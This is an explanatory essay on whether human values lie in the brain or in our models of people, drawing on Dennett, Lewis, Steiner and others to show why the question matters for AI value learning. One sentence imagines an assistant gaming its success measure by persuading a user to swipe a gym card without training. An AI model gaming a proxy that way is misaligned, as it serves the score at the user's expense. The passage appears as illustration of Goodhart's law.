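# Are human values in the brain, or in our models of people?

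## The question and the terms it needs

People use wants, preferences and values to explain and predict what others do. Philosophers disagree about what these terms describe. Some hold that a person's values are brain states that a complete enough neuroscience would find. Others hold that values belong to the models people build to make sense of each other, and that the brain contains only the machinery whose behaviour those models predict. Neuroscientists and psychologists have produced relevant evidence, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the dispute because some of them hope to build machines that learn what people value.

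Suppose Ines's flatmate tells a caller that Ines wants to go to the gym. What would make this true? Going there would not be enough, since Ines might go only to return a borrowed towel, and she can want to go and still stay on the sofa. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. This explains how Ines can want to go and still stay at home, because people don't always act on their dispositions. But something must still make it true that her disposition is aimed at the gym and not at an hour away from her flatmate.

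### Three answers

On the brain-state answer, that something is in her head. The matching view of belief is representationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006), representationalists hold that a believer has in the mind or brain a representation with the same content as the belief, ready for use in inference and action, and most philosophers of mind probably accept most of this picture. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took the representations to be sentences in an innate "language of thought". Timothy Schroeder has made a more specific proposal about desires, which he identifies with the brain's mechanisms for reward-based learning. On his view, Ines wants to go to the gym if her brain uses representations of going there to drive that kind of learning. One odd consequence, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a creature that could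 neither move nor feel might still desire sunny days.

On the model answer, "she wants to go to the gym" is true only within a model that predicts Ines well. The gym example comes from Charlie Steiner's essay *The AI is the model*. Steiner imagines an AI with an excellent predictive model of the world at the level of atoms. No state in that model is what he wants when he wants to go to the gym. He can want it only in a more abstract model that contains a "Charlie" with desires. That model must also contain abstract versions of "go" and "gym", because his plans refer to them.

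Byrne's *Interpretivism* formulates and examines a stricter version. On this version, a person believes or desires something if and only if an imaginary Ideal Interpreter, given the chance, would be disposed to ascribe that belief or desire to her. The Ideal Interpreter knows the relevant non-mental facts and makes no mistakes in applying the rules of interpretation. Ines's flatmate can still be wrong, because his verdict may differ from the Ideal Interpreter's. Instrumentalists go further, and many of them say that ascribing beliefs is useful even though no definite underlying facts settle what people really believe.

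The pattern answer lies between these. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists define in terms of real forces. He illustrated when a pattern is real with six printed frames of 900 dots, all made from one recipe (ten black dots, ten white dots, and so on) but with different amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. When the noise is slight, sending the recipe and a list of exceptions takes fewer. In the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that the recipe saves nothing. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Applied to Ines, the test compares a record of every particle in her body over a month with a few sentences about what she wants and believes. If the sentences describe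 her comings and goings far more briefly, with some exceptions, the pattern is in her, though it appears only at that level of description.

The model answer and the pattern answer are similar, but they differ in what decides whether a person has a given value. In the model answer it is an interpreter's verdict, and in the pattern answer it is whether the pattern allows a shorter description of behaviour. Dennett's readers disagree about which one he holds. Byrne counts him as an interpretivist, citing a 1979 passage in which Dennett equates believing something with having that belief in the best, most predictive interpretation of one's behaviour. By 1991 Dennett was calling his position "mild realism" and contrasting it with the view of Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders.

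An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the other two answers differ from the brain-state answer. An alien called Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a party activist, and nobody knows what is inside his head. Someone who gives the brain-state answer has to look inside before saying that he wants his team to win, whereas the other two answers let us judge from his conduct. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland argue that beliefs are posits of a false folk theory that a mature science of the brain will discard. If the same is true of desires, the flatmate's claim is never literally true of anyone.

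### Preferences, values and rewards

Some technical terms recur in the debate, and the example of Ines can illustrate all of them. Suppose that each of her evenings is either dry or wet, and that she either goes to the gym or stays in.

A *preference* is a ranking of one option or outcome above another, ascribed to a person. For example, Ines prefers the gym to the sofa on dry evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) calls preferences subjective comparative evaluations, because they belong to an agent and rate one thing against another. Economists have argued over whether preferences are mental at all. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. On that definition, Ines's preference for the gym would consist in her choosing it. Economists have largely not followed him. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective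 total comparative evaluations*, defends the mental reading and rejects the theory of "revealed" preference, while *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) argues that economics doesn't need the kind of explicit definition Hausman seeks. This dispute is similar to the one over the flatmate's claim, and much economic theory has been developed without settling it.

*Values* are what a person cares about, including general and lasting concerns. Ines cares about her health and about not letting down a friend who trains with her, and these concerns last beyond any particular Tuesday. They also explain her preference for going to the gym. She goes partly to be healthy, and she wants to be healthy at least partly for its own sake. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking of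 options alone therefore leaves out much of what those values mean to them.

A *policy* is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation. A *reward function* gives a number to each situation and action, and an observer treats the agent as seeking to maximise that number. For Ines the two might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Evening | Her policy | Reward for going | Reward for staying in |
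|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Go | 3 | 1 |
| Wet | Stay in | 0 | 1 |

An agent that always took the higher number would follow exactly this policy. Real people waver, so researchers often use a noisier rule, Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give as

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

In words, the probability of a choice c is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected utility, where β is a "rationality parameter". When β is zero, Ines goes to the gym half the time. When β is 1 and the table's numbers are the utilities, she goes on about 88 per cent of dry evenings and 27 per cent of wet ones. As β grows, her choices approach the policy in the table. An observer still ascribes these utilities to her, and her behaviour does surprisingly little to determine them. A theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann makes this precise.

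A *reward signal*, unlike a reward function, is a physical signal in a brain or machine that drives learning. When Ines finishes a workout, activity in the dopamine-releasing system of her brain may make her more likely to return. A neuroscientist could in principle record that activity with instruments, but no instrument records the 3 in the table. If a drug set off the same activity while she lay on the sofa, the signal would be strong, but the reward function would still give her 1 for staying in. The shared word "reward" makes the two easy to confuse. The signal's role is also in dispute. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo identified episodes of pleasure with dopamine release in this system, while Schroeder takes pleasure to be one of the system's effects.

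*Value learning* is the attempt to make an AI infer what people value and act on it. An assistant program that watched Ines for a month, worked out something like the table and booked her a class on dry evenings would be doing this on a small scale. A common technique is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and learns a policy.) A standing worry about any such inference is *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure optimised hard stops tracking what it was meant to measure. If the assistant scored its success by how often Ines swiped her membership card, it might score highest by persuading her to swipe the card and leave without taking a class.

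### What reading off demands

In its strongest form, the brain-state answer is that Ines's values can be *read off* her brain. To read off her values is to derive them from a full physical description of her brain, with no further choice of interpretation. If this is possible, two investigators who have the same full description and reason without error must reach the same values. If one concludes that she wants to be fit and the other that she wants people to admire her, and neither has missed a physical fact, then their conclusions depend on some assumption besides the physical facts.

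The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic statement of the problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He supposes that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and what causes what in him. We don't yet know what he believes, what he desires or what his words mean, and the task is to "solve for the rest" from the physical facts.

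Lewis does not expect the physical facts alone to yield the solution, so he adds six principles. Two of them bear most directly on desire. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for his bodily movements, so that what he does has the highest expected utility given those beliefs and desires. Under the Principle of Charity, Karl should desire what the interpreter thinks he ought to desire, with allowance for his history and training. Whether this solution counts as reading off depends on the status of the principles. Lewis regards them as common-sense platitudes that implicitly define words like "desire". If he is right, applying them is no more a choice than using the word correctly. A critic can reply that the interpreter's own views enter through the judgment about what Karl ought to desire.

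Lewis leaves it open how far the solution is unique. He concedes that when no assignment fits all the principles perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and he mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he does not accept that two different assignments of desires could both fit perfectly. A proof of that, he writes, would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He offers this as a credo, without argument. His physical facts also cover Karl's whole body and its history, so the claim that values can be read off a brain alone is stronger than his. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) calls even his statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", fit only for a Karl who was the single member of his kind.

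Several weaker claims are easy to confuse with reading off. One is that values depend on the brain, meaning that two people who are physically identical, and perhaps in identical surroundings, could not differ in their values. Lewis presupposes this sort of dependence and calls it a minimal materialism. But he points out that it allows indeterminacy, since there may be two equally correct interpretations of Karl, provided that both are equally correct for his double. Byrne adds that interpretivism would also imply this dependence, because the Ideal Interpreter would surely not interpret two people differently unless they or their surroundings differed physically. Someone can therefore accept that values depend entirely on physical facts and still give the model answer.

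A second weaker claim is that brain data help to predict choices. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses a frog that snaps at a small metal ball flying past. A scientist who knew the frog's brain well might predict every flick of its tongue, but the predictions wouldn't settle whether the frog was after a fly, food, or any small dark moving thing. Likewise, a brain scan at noon might show that Ines will go to the gym at six without settling what she wants from going.

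People can know one another's values in practice, but this is separate from whether the physical facts determine those values. Ines's friends know plenty about what she cares for without having seen her brain. Her values might also follow strictly from the physical facts even if nobody could ever collect those facts or carry out the derivation. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and he says explicitly that he is not asking how anyone could find out what Karl desires.

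### Why builders of AI care

A system told to find our values needs to know what kind of thing to look for. Petersen thinks human values are too complex for programmers to write down, so the best hope for a safe and very powerful AI may be one that learns them. One obstacle he lists is that nobody knows how to get from a system's physical or computational structure to the content of its values. If the brain-state answer is right, the system should look for a state of the brain, and better measurement and better theories of the brain should help find it. If the model answer is right, someone has to choose a way of modelling people before there is anything to find. If the pattern answer is right, the system should look at whatever level of description makes a person's conduct simple. Much current work skips this question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that the common methods of training AI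 on human choices or judgements assume that a reward or utility function models people's preferences well, and then optimise it. Steiner once hoped to extract such a function and hand it to a separate planning program. He gave up the idea, partly because a function that ranked whole histories of the world would be too large to build or use, and he came to think that a compressed version would be more or less the entire AI.

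## Dennett's Martians and the intentional stance

Anyone who gives the pattern answer needs a reason to think that the pattern belongs to Ines and not just to whoever is watching her. Dennett (1981) offers one in *True Believers*. He thinks belief is perfectly objective, but that people can detect it only by adopting a certain predictive strategy, and can confirm it only by seeing how well the strategy works. He treats desire in the same way. His account draws on two views of belief that philosophers usually treat as rivals. In the first, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether she has a virus, which is a fact inside her that observers guess at. In the second, it is like asking whether she has style or talent, and the answer depends on what the questioner is interested in.

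### Three ways to predict

Dennett calls the strategies "stances". Someone who takes the *physical stance* works out what a thing consists of and applies the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips, but predicting what the clock will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance.

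The *intentional stance* has four steps. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, works out what it ought to desire on the same basis, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Ines's flatmate does this without effort. Ines has seen the timetable, so she knows the class starts at six, and she wants to be fit, so the flatmate predicts that she will leave at half past five.

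Dennett gives rules for working out what an agent ought to believe and want. The predictor assumes that the agent believes all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool still knows that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. For desires, the predictor starts with survival, freedom from pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, and adds whatever the agent believes to be the best means to these. Bizarre or harmful desires need a special explanation too. The predictor first assumes that the agent is perfectly rational, then revises that assumption downward as the case requires.

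Speech lets people ascribe much more specific desires. Nobody could tell that a man wants a two-egg mushroom omelet and a half bottle of white Burgundy unless he asked for them. But Dennett points out that language also forces people to ask for something more specific than they wanted. He imagines a customer who orders baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "Yes sir. How many?" People answer similar questions all day, and then come to care about getting exactly what they named. Dennett thinks this makes it easy to suppose, wrongly, that desires in general are like sentences stored in the head.

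Dennett answers the possible objection that the strategy works on anything by requiring it to give us new predictive power. His example is the lectern in his lecture room. We could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. He disqualifies the lectern because we already knew that it would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The stance adds a great deal of predictive power when we apply it to people. In a typical chess position, we can use it to narrow a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. We can't use it to predict exactly which shares a trader will buy, but we may be able to predict with confidence that he won't buy utilities today. Steiner later used the stance to explain what human values are.

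### What the Martians miss

Perhaps this power only reflects human limits, and a more intelligent being could do without it. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. These Martians can predict everything from the motions of particles, and they never treat anyone as having beliefs or desires. They see no brokers or bids on Wall Street, but they can predict days in advance which ink marks will appear on the tape headed "Closing Dow Jones Industrial Average". If they don't need to treat us as believers, then it seems that we are believers only to observers as limited as ourselves.

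Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who decides to order 500 shares of General Motors. A Martian predicts the exact motions of the broker's fingers as he dials and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords as he speaks. Dennett says the Martian has still missed a real pattern in the world he is observing if he doesn't see that indefinitely many other motions and vibrations, even those of other people, would have left the later course of the market unchanged. Similarly, Dennett argues, you don't understand an engine unless you see that several different devices can go into the spark plug socket and do the same job.

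The Martian's data are complete. He could calculate what the market would have done if the broker had dialled with his left hand, and repeat the calculation for every other variation. But he has no reason to group these cases together, because they have little in common physically and are alike only as ways of ordering 500 shares.

In a second story, the Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after a phone call. They hear Mrs Gardner say that her caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic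 to him, because the human knows nothing about the intersection.

Dennett admits a flaw in this story. A Martian who enters a contest with an Earthling already treats the Earthling as having beliefs and a desire to win. Dennett uses this to argue that creatures who observe, predict and communicate can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves. A member of his audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could calculate the Earthling's motions too, so the Earthling's prediction would not surprise him. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that something with so little information about the car could produce a true sentence about it.

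In the example, the Martian can predict everything that happens without knowing what people want. The physical facts may still determine what the broker desires. Dennett doesn't claim otherwise, since he thinks the pattern exists and can be described whether or not anyone looks for it.

### How much noise a pattern can bear

"Pattern" is a loose word, and in *Real Patterns* Dennett tightened it with the compression test described earlier. His six frames of 900 dots had noise levels of 25, 10, 25, 1, 33 and 50 per cent. He doesn't work out how much the recipe saves in each frame, but information theory gives an estimate. If each dot independently has a chance *p* of coming out the wrong colour, an exact message about the frame must have an average length of at least

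900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits,

apart from the few bits that state the recipe.

| Noise | Frames | Wrong dots expected | Shortest average message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | D | 9 | 73 bits |
| 10% | B | 90 | 422 bits |
| 25% | A and C | 225 | 730 bits |
| 33% | E | 297 | 823 bits |
| 50% | F | 450 | 900 bits |

The pattern therefore fades gradually. A simple list of exceptions would compress the frames less than these figures show. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so listing 90 exceptions would already cancel the whole saving. The bars in the noisier frames still count as a pattern by Dennett's test, because a more efficient code exists. Some researchers have since applied the idea of compression to the brain's reward signals.

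Dennett places the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, between the dots and people. It runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, and an observer can see all of it. Yet a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, and so can play chess. To predict its next move, someone who knows only the rule would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, while someone who guesses that it is playing chess can look for White's best move. This shortcut is risky, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. But it avoids an enormous amount of calculation, and only someone who thinks of trying the chess description can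 use it.

In practice people usually want a description of the data that is good enough to act on, rather than an exact copy, and Dennett allows that more than one such description can be right. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot in a series by assuming equal bars, and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his much more complicated rule is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown claims that his pattern is more real. Jones answers that his own takes less work, lets him place more bets, and is making him just as rich. Dennett sees no grounds for calling one pattern right and the other wrong. Some later philosophers want a stricter test. According to a summary by Geometry Matters, Millhouse argues that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation it requires.

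### Two good interpretations of one person

The idea that there may be no single right interpretation goes back to W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and either translation will fit everything the speakers are disposed to say if the linguist adjusts the translations of other words. Quine concluded that no fact settles which translation is correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* extends the point to belief, stating that there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

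Donald Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) widened the task from translating a language to interpreting its speakers. An interpreter who starts from nothing can't use detailed knowledge of what the speakers believe, because finding that out is part of her task. She also can't infer their beliefs from what they say until she knows what their words mean. So she has to work out their beliefs and meanings together.

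Lewis regarded this as only one part of the problem of Karl, and he preferred to start with desires and beliefs. His interpreter first finds the beliefs and desires that make sense of all Karl's movements, given Karl's history of evidence, without giving his speech special attention. Only then does she work out what his words mean. Lewis suggests that she look for a common set of basic values that would produce her desires if combined with her beliefs, and Karl's desires if combined with his, so she needn't assume that Karl wants what she wants. The match need only be approximate, because training can change basic values as well as beliefs, as it might have if Karl had learned to like raw eel.

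Lewis thinks that if the physical facts don't settle what Karl wants, nothing does. He also grants Quine that the meanings of whole sentences may leave the meanings of their parts open. He refuses to accept that two different interpretations could both be perfect, but this doesn't conflict with Dennett's view, because Dennett thinks no interpretation of a human being fits perfectly. Dennett's rival interpretations are imperfect compromises, and Lewis had already conceded that several of those may be equally good.

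Dennett thinks rival interpretations of a person can differ more than Davidson allowed. Davidson compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, two ways of recording the same temperatures, but Dennett argues that rival interpretations can lead to different predictions. He imagines that Brown and Jones both interpret a woman, Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but Brown predicts that she will take her own life and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count this as noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett holds that if both predict well over the long run, and neither can improve his account by studying where the other succeeded, no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believes and wants.

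A defender of the brain-state answer will want to look inside Ella's brain. Dennett concedes that a close enough look, shortly before she acted, would have favoured Brown's account over Jones's. But he says that anyone who looks has dropped to the design or physical stance, and that one such episode no more refutes Jones's whole account than one wrong prediction would. His reply is persuasive if the brain shows only what Ella is about to do, as his example assumes, but less so if it also contains something that explains her choices over many years.

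Dennett doesn't think that every interpretation is acceptable. Someone who can defend their interpretation only by saying that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates is probably wrong. In *True Believers* he also calls radically different but equally good interpretations of human beings "practically negligible", and borrows a comparison with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded text is, the smaller the chance that two unrelated solutions will both make sense of it, and a human life is like a very long text. Brown and Jones agree about most of Ella's life, but they disagree about something as important as whether she wants to live.

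### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that the right behaviour is not enough for a mind. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further remark, it searches for conversations that match the whole exchange so far. The machine will reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He also argues that a similar list could in principle control a robot that behaved as well as a person in every situation, because sense organs need to distinguish only a finite number of inputs in a finite time.

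Block is arguing against a definition of intelligence, but he thinks it plausible that intelligence consists in having beliefs, desires and the like that change one another in certain ways, so his example also bears on wanting. If the machine prints that it would love a cup of tea, anyone who takes the intentional stance will predict its next few remarks quite well, yet nothing in the machine seems to want tea. The machine still meets Dennett's standard, which counts any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in volume as a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

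An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block estimates that the list would contain about 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his target is a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine need only be logically possible. McCarthy had already questioned the use of such cases in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), where he held that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories. If he is right, we should not expect these concepts to apply clearly in every imaginable state of the world, especially one as far from ours as the one containing Block's machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

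Dennett could further reply with his own argument that his criterion severely constrains how a real believer works inside. When engineers add ten per cent to what a system must handle, they tend to make it orders of magnitude more complicated, so a finite, fast and adaptable brain must use some compact method. If so, no actual creature that passes Dennett's test is a lookup table. But Block can accept this and still be right that inner processing matters. He considers a definition that excludes machines whose search grows explosively, and observes that anyone who adopts it has already conceded his point. Dennett's test may pick out the right creatures in the real world partly because of how those creatures work inside.

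Block also describes a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant because the grandmasters are. Someone who believes in real patterns can similarly say that the pattern of wants in the machine's printed replies is real and comes from the programmers' idea of Aunt Bertha.

### Stored desires, or none at all

Block's argument leaves open what has to be inside the head. Fodor gave a definite answer that Dennett calls "industrial-strength Realism". On this view, Ines's wish is one of the stored representations described earlier, and it helps to cause her trip to the gym. When we use everyday psychology, we detect such representations dimly, through noise. Fodor's view implies that beliefs and desires are real only if the same pattern also exists more cleanly in the brain. Dennett compares this with the program that produced his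 six frames, which started with a perfect set of bars and then added noise.

Dennett replies that clear patterns don't always start out clear. He made a second set of frames by scattering black dots loosely around five centres. He then placed a small window at random spots on the frame, each time changing all the dots inside it to the majority colour. After enough repetitions, the vague clumps became bars with fairly sharp edges, although no instruction specified any edges. Dennett and Churchland both suspect that words do something similar to the mind, making loose underlying states look like definite beliefs and desires.

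If a desire is only a pattern, how could it cause anything? Dennett gives the example of a sign in a restaurant window that reads "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by will affect the crowd more than changing its colour or lettering. He concludes that beliefs have causal powers and that the intentional level is the right level for finding those powers. A follower of Fodor can accept this result and still ask how the sign's meaning physically causes anyone to move.

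Dennett and Fodor are closer on the facts than this suggests. In *True Believers*, Dennett expects some version of the language of thought to prove correct, provided its defenders allow the basic claim to be loosened enough. He reasons that the brain must have some flexible and compact way of representing things, and human language is the only model we have of such a system. But he denies that the success of the intentional stance already proves the hypothesis. If neuroscientists looked for stored sentences and found none, Fodor would have to conclude that people have no beliefs or desires, while Dennett would conclude that something else produces the pattern.

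Churchland would welcome Fodor's unhappy conclusion. He agrees that everyday psychology predicts people remarkably well, but he regards a sentence about someone's beliefs as a one-dimensional projection of a state with more dimensions. He expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people will give up the old one, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett answers that greater accuracy isn't enough. A neuron-level description will predict some of what everyday psychology treats as noise, but it may be almost as long as a full list of the data and far too slow to use. He allows that someone could find a better system that is about as simple, and offers to discuss betting odds on it. His argument shows that progress in neuroscience wouldn't by itself do away with desires, but it can't rule out the discovery Churchland hopes for.

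### Is Dennett a realist about desires?

Dennett is a realist about beliefs and desires, in a moderate sense. If the best account of Ines includes a wish to be fit, and it predicts her as well as such accounts usually do, then she has the wish. Her flatmate can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter. Dennett defends this against Rorty by comparing the stance with astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns, but he says people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them.

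Dennett doesn't accept that there is always a fact about exactly what someone wants. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, the rules of interpretation may not produce a stable interpretation. Dennett says that in such cases there is no fact about what the person wants, and that this is itself an objective fact. A stricter realist would say that the person still has a definite set of desires, which the intentional strategy fails to detect.

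Readers disagree about Dennett partly because they disagree about his examples. When he compared beliefs to centres of gravity, Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett's own statements also support different readings. He says a pattern can exist without anyone having noticed it, yet he defines a pattern as something an observer could in principle recognise. When two patterns are equally good, he leaves the choice to the observer's practical purposes, which to someone like Fodor sounds like giving up on the facts. He ended *Real Patterns* by declining to say whether his view was a sort of realism or a sort of instrumentalism, because he thought the view was clearer than either label. In *Get Real* (Dennett 1994), he was still replying to critics, and one of the fourteen essays he answered was titled "Dennett's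 Logical Behaviorism".

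## The thermostat argument that wants belong to the model

Dennett thought that a want can be a real pattern in what someone does, even though people can detect it only by treating that person as an agent. Charlie Steiner, who supplied the gym example, starts from the same stance but reaches a less realist conclusion. He argues that humans are not agents, in the same sense that thermostats are not. He accepts that people want things in the everyday sense, meaning that models that include wants are useful for predicting people. But he denies that a person's physical state determines one privileged list of their wants. If he is right, even a complete description of Ines's brain would not let anyone read off her values.

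### From a warm house to a bag of Doritos

Steiner's thermostat has one temperature sensor, one set point and one output, which turns the furnace on while the sensor reads below the set point. In an ordinary house, we can predict what it does by supposing that it wants the house to be at 20 degrees. If someone blocks the vents that carry warm air upstairs, the bedrooms go cold and the thermostat does nothing to unblock them. It acts as if it wanted only the downstairs to be at 20 degrees.

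We can repair the model by saying that this is what the thermostat wants. The new model works in both houses, but it fails if someone puts a candle next to the sensor, because the furnace will stay off while the rest of the downstairs cools. So we say that the thermostat wants the air around its sensor to be at 20 degrees. Each repair makes the model work in more environments, but also makes it more physical and less like a description of an agent. Steiner continues the repairs until the thermostat "wants" to raise its output signal when the incoming voltage is lower than the voltage set by the dial, at which point the word adds nothing and we may as well use physics.

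He thinks the same thing happens with people. In the environment where humans evolved, he would have behaved like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If Doritos are within reach, he eats those instead, so the model has to become "Charlie wants to eat things that taste good". If someone pumps heroin into his brain, he will behave like someone who wants more heroin. To predict that, we have to describe his anatomy and chemistry instead of his tastes.

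Steiner concludes that true values aren't located at any one of these levels. The fruit model is useful in the ancestral environment and the taste model is useful in a wider range of environments, but neither describes what he really wanted. In his view, anyone who knows all the physical facts about the thermostat and still asks what it really wants has confused a property of our models with a property of the object.

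Some levels of description are still better than others. Steiner told a commenter that if God had ordained some true values, their most natural description could be at any level, including chemistry. But he is confident that a simple chemical description will be a bad generalisation from the way people ordinarily talk about their values. So the most accurate model of a person needn't be the best guide to what that person values.

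### Limits of the model or mistakes by the person

The fruit model predicts badly in a shop full of Doritos. Steiner says this is because the shop lies outside the range of environments in which the model works, and that there is no further fact about which food he really wants. His argument depends on this premise, but there are two other possible explanations. He may have wanted tasty food all along, and the shop revealed it, or he may still want to eat well, and the Doritos lead him into a mistake. He explicitly rejects the idea that Doritos fulfil his true values better than berries do. He says less about the possibility that eating them is a mistake, which is how many people would describe it afterwards.

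The thermostat makes the premise look more obvious than it is, because a thermostat has no standards of its own by which it could be mistaken. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, points out that a single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does that we might describe in terms of goals. We can say that its switch closes at 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens at 70, and explain why, without saying that it tries to keep the room near 68. People seem different. Ines can get to the gym by tram or by bicycle, and if her card fails she can talk her way past the desk. It is hard to see what these actions have in common without mentioning the gym, so talk of her goals may not be dispensable as it is for the thermostat.

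Steiner has a better argument for the human case, which uses his own driving as an example. Driving is risky, so an interpreter who takes survival as his goal will call it irrational and explain it by his culture and his poor intuitive feel for statistics. Another interpreter may treat his relaxed attitude to driving as reasonable, and will then have to give him a more complicated goal than survival. When someone suggested that evolution tells us a lot about what people probably want, Steiner replied that it does so only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want, which requires having already interpreted some of them.

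The driving example shows that behavior alone may not distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference. Someone who thinks values are brain states can accept everything Steiner says about fruit and Doritos and still expect evidence from the brain to distinguish the two. Steiner's examples illustrate his view that the physical facts don't determine which choices were mistakes, but they don't prove it.

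A limited range doesn't make a want unreal either. In Dennett's Game of Life example, stray debris can wreck the chess-playing pattern, but Dennett still thinks the pattern is there while it lasts. Steiner calls the thermostat's wants a convenient fiction, but someone who thinks wants are real patterns could accept Steiner's whole sequence of repairs and say that each model describes a real pattern within its own range.

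### A robot that shoots at blue

The blogger Scott Alexander (2011), in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, had already described a machine whose apparent goal similarly fails to explain its behaviour. The robot rolls forward, scans with its camera, and fires a laser at anything that registers as blue enough. Anyone watching would say it is trying to rid the world of blue objects. But if a grey projector casts a blue hologram in front of it, the robot repeatedly shoots the hologram and ignores the projector. It also does nothing to stop someone fitting its camera with a colour-inverting lens, after which it shoots yellow things.

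Alexander then gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence but no access to the robot's program. The module can learn about the robot only by watching what it does, so it too may conclude that its mission is to destroy blue objects. Once the lens is on, it knows that it is shooting yellow objects, and it may feel ashamed and wonder why it lacks the will to destroy blue ones.

We could try to save the original description by saying that the robot minimises whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. He thinks we were wrong to call the robot a blue-minimiser at all, because it only executes behaviour and doesn't maximise or minimise anything. If the US Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, the goal belonged to the department. But Steiner thinks such descriptions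 are still useful while the environment stays within their range.

A commenter who favoured control theory, the study of systems that hold some quantity near a target, thought Alexander had explained the robot's goal without showing that it wasn't real. A robot surrounded by blue objects that lasers can't damage is still a control system, even though it can't overcome the disturbances it faces. Alexander answered that a machine with a real goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to build cars, because the change would let more terrorists survive. The commenter required only that a system push something towards a target, while Alexander required a goal that persists when the context changes. Many human wants would fail Alexander's test. For example, Ines may want to train but do nothing to stop a long, wet winter from weakening that wish.

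Stuart Armstrong, in *An algorithm with preferences*, uses the robot to distinguish what a thing does, what it is and what it wants. The robot's output, such as firing the laser, is what it does, and its program is what it is. What it wants is an interpretation of its behaviour, and possibly of its program, as a goal and a procedure for pursuing it. We know the robot's program completely, but on Armstrong's account we still have to supply this interpretation ourselves.

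### Asking people what they want

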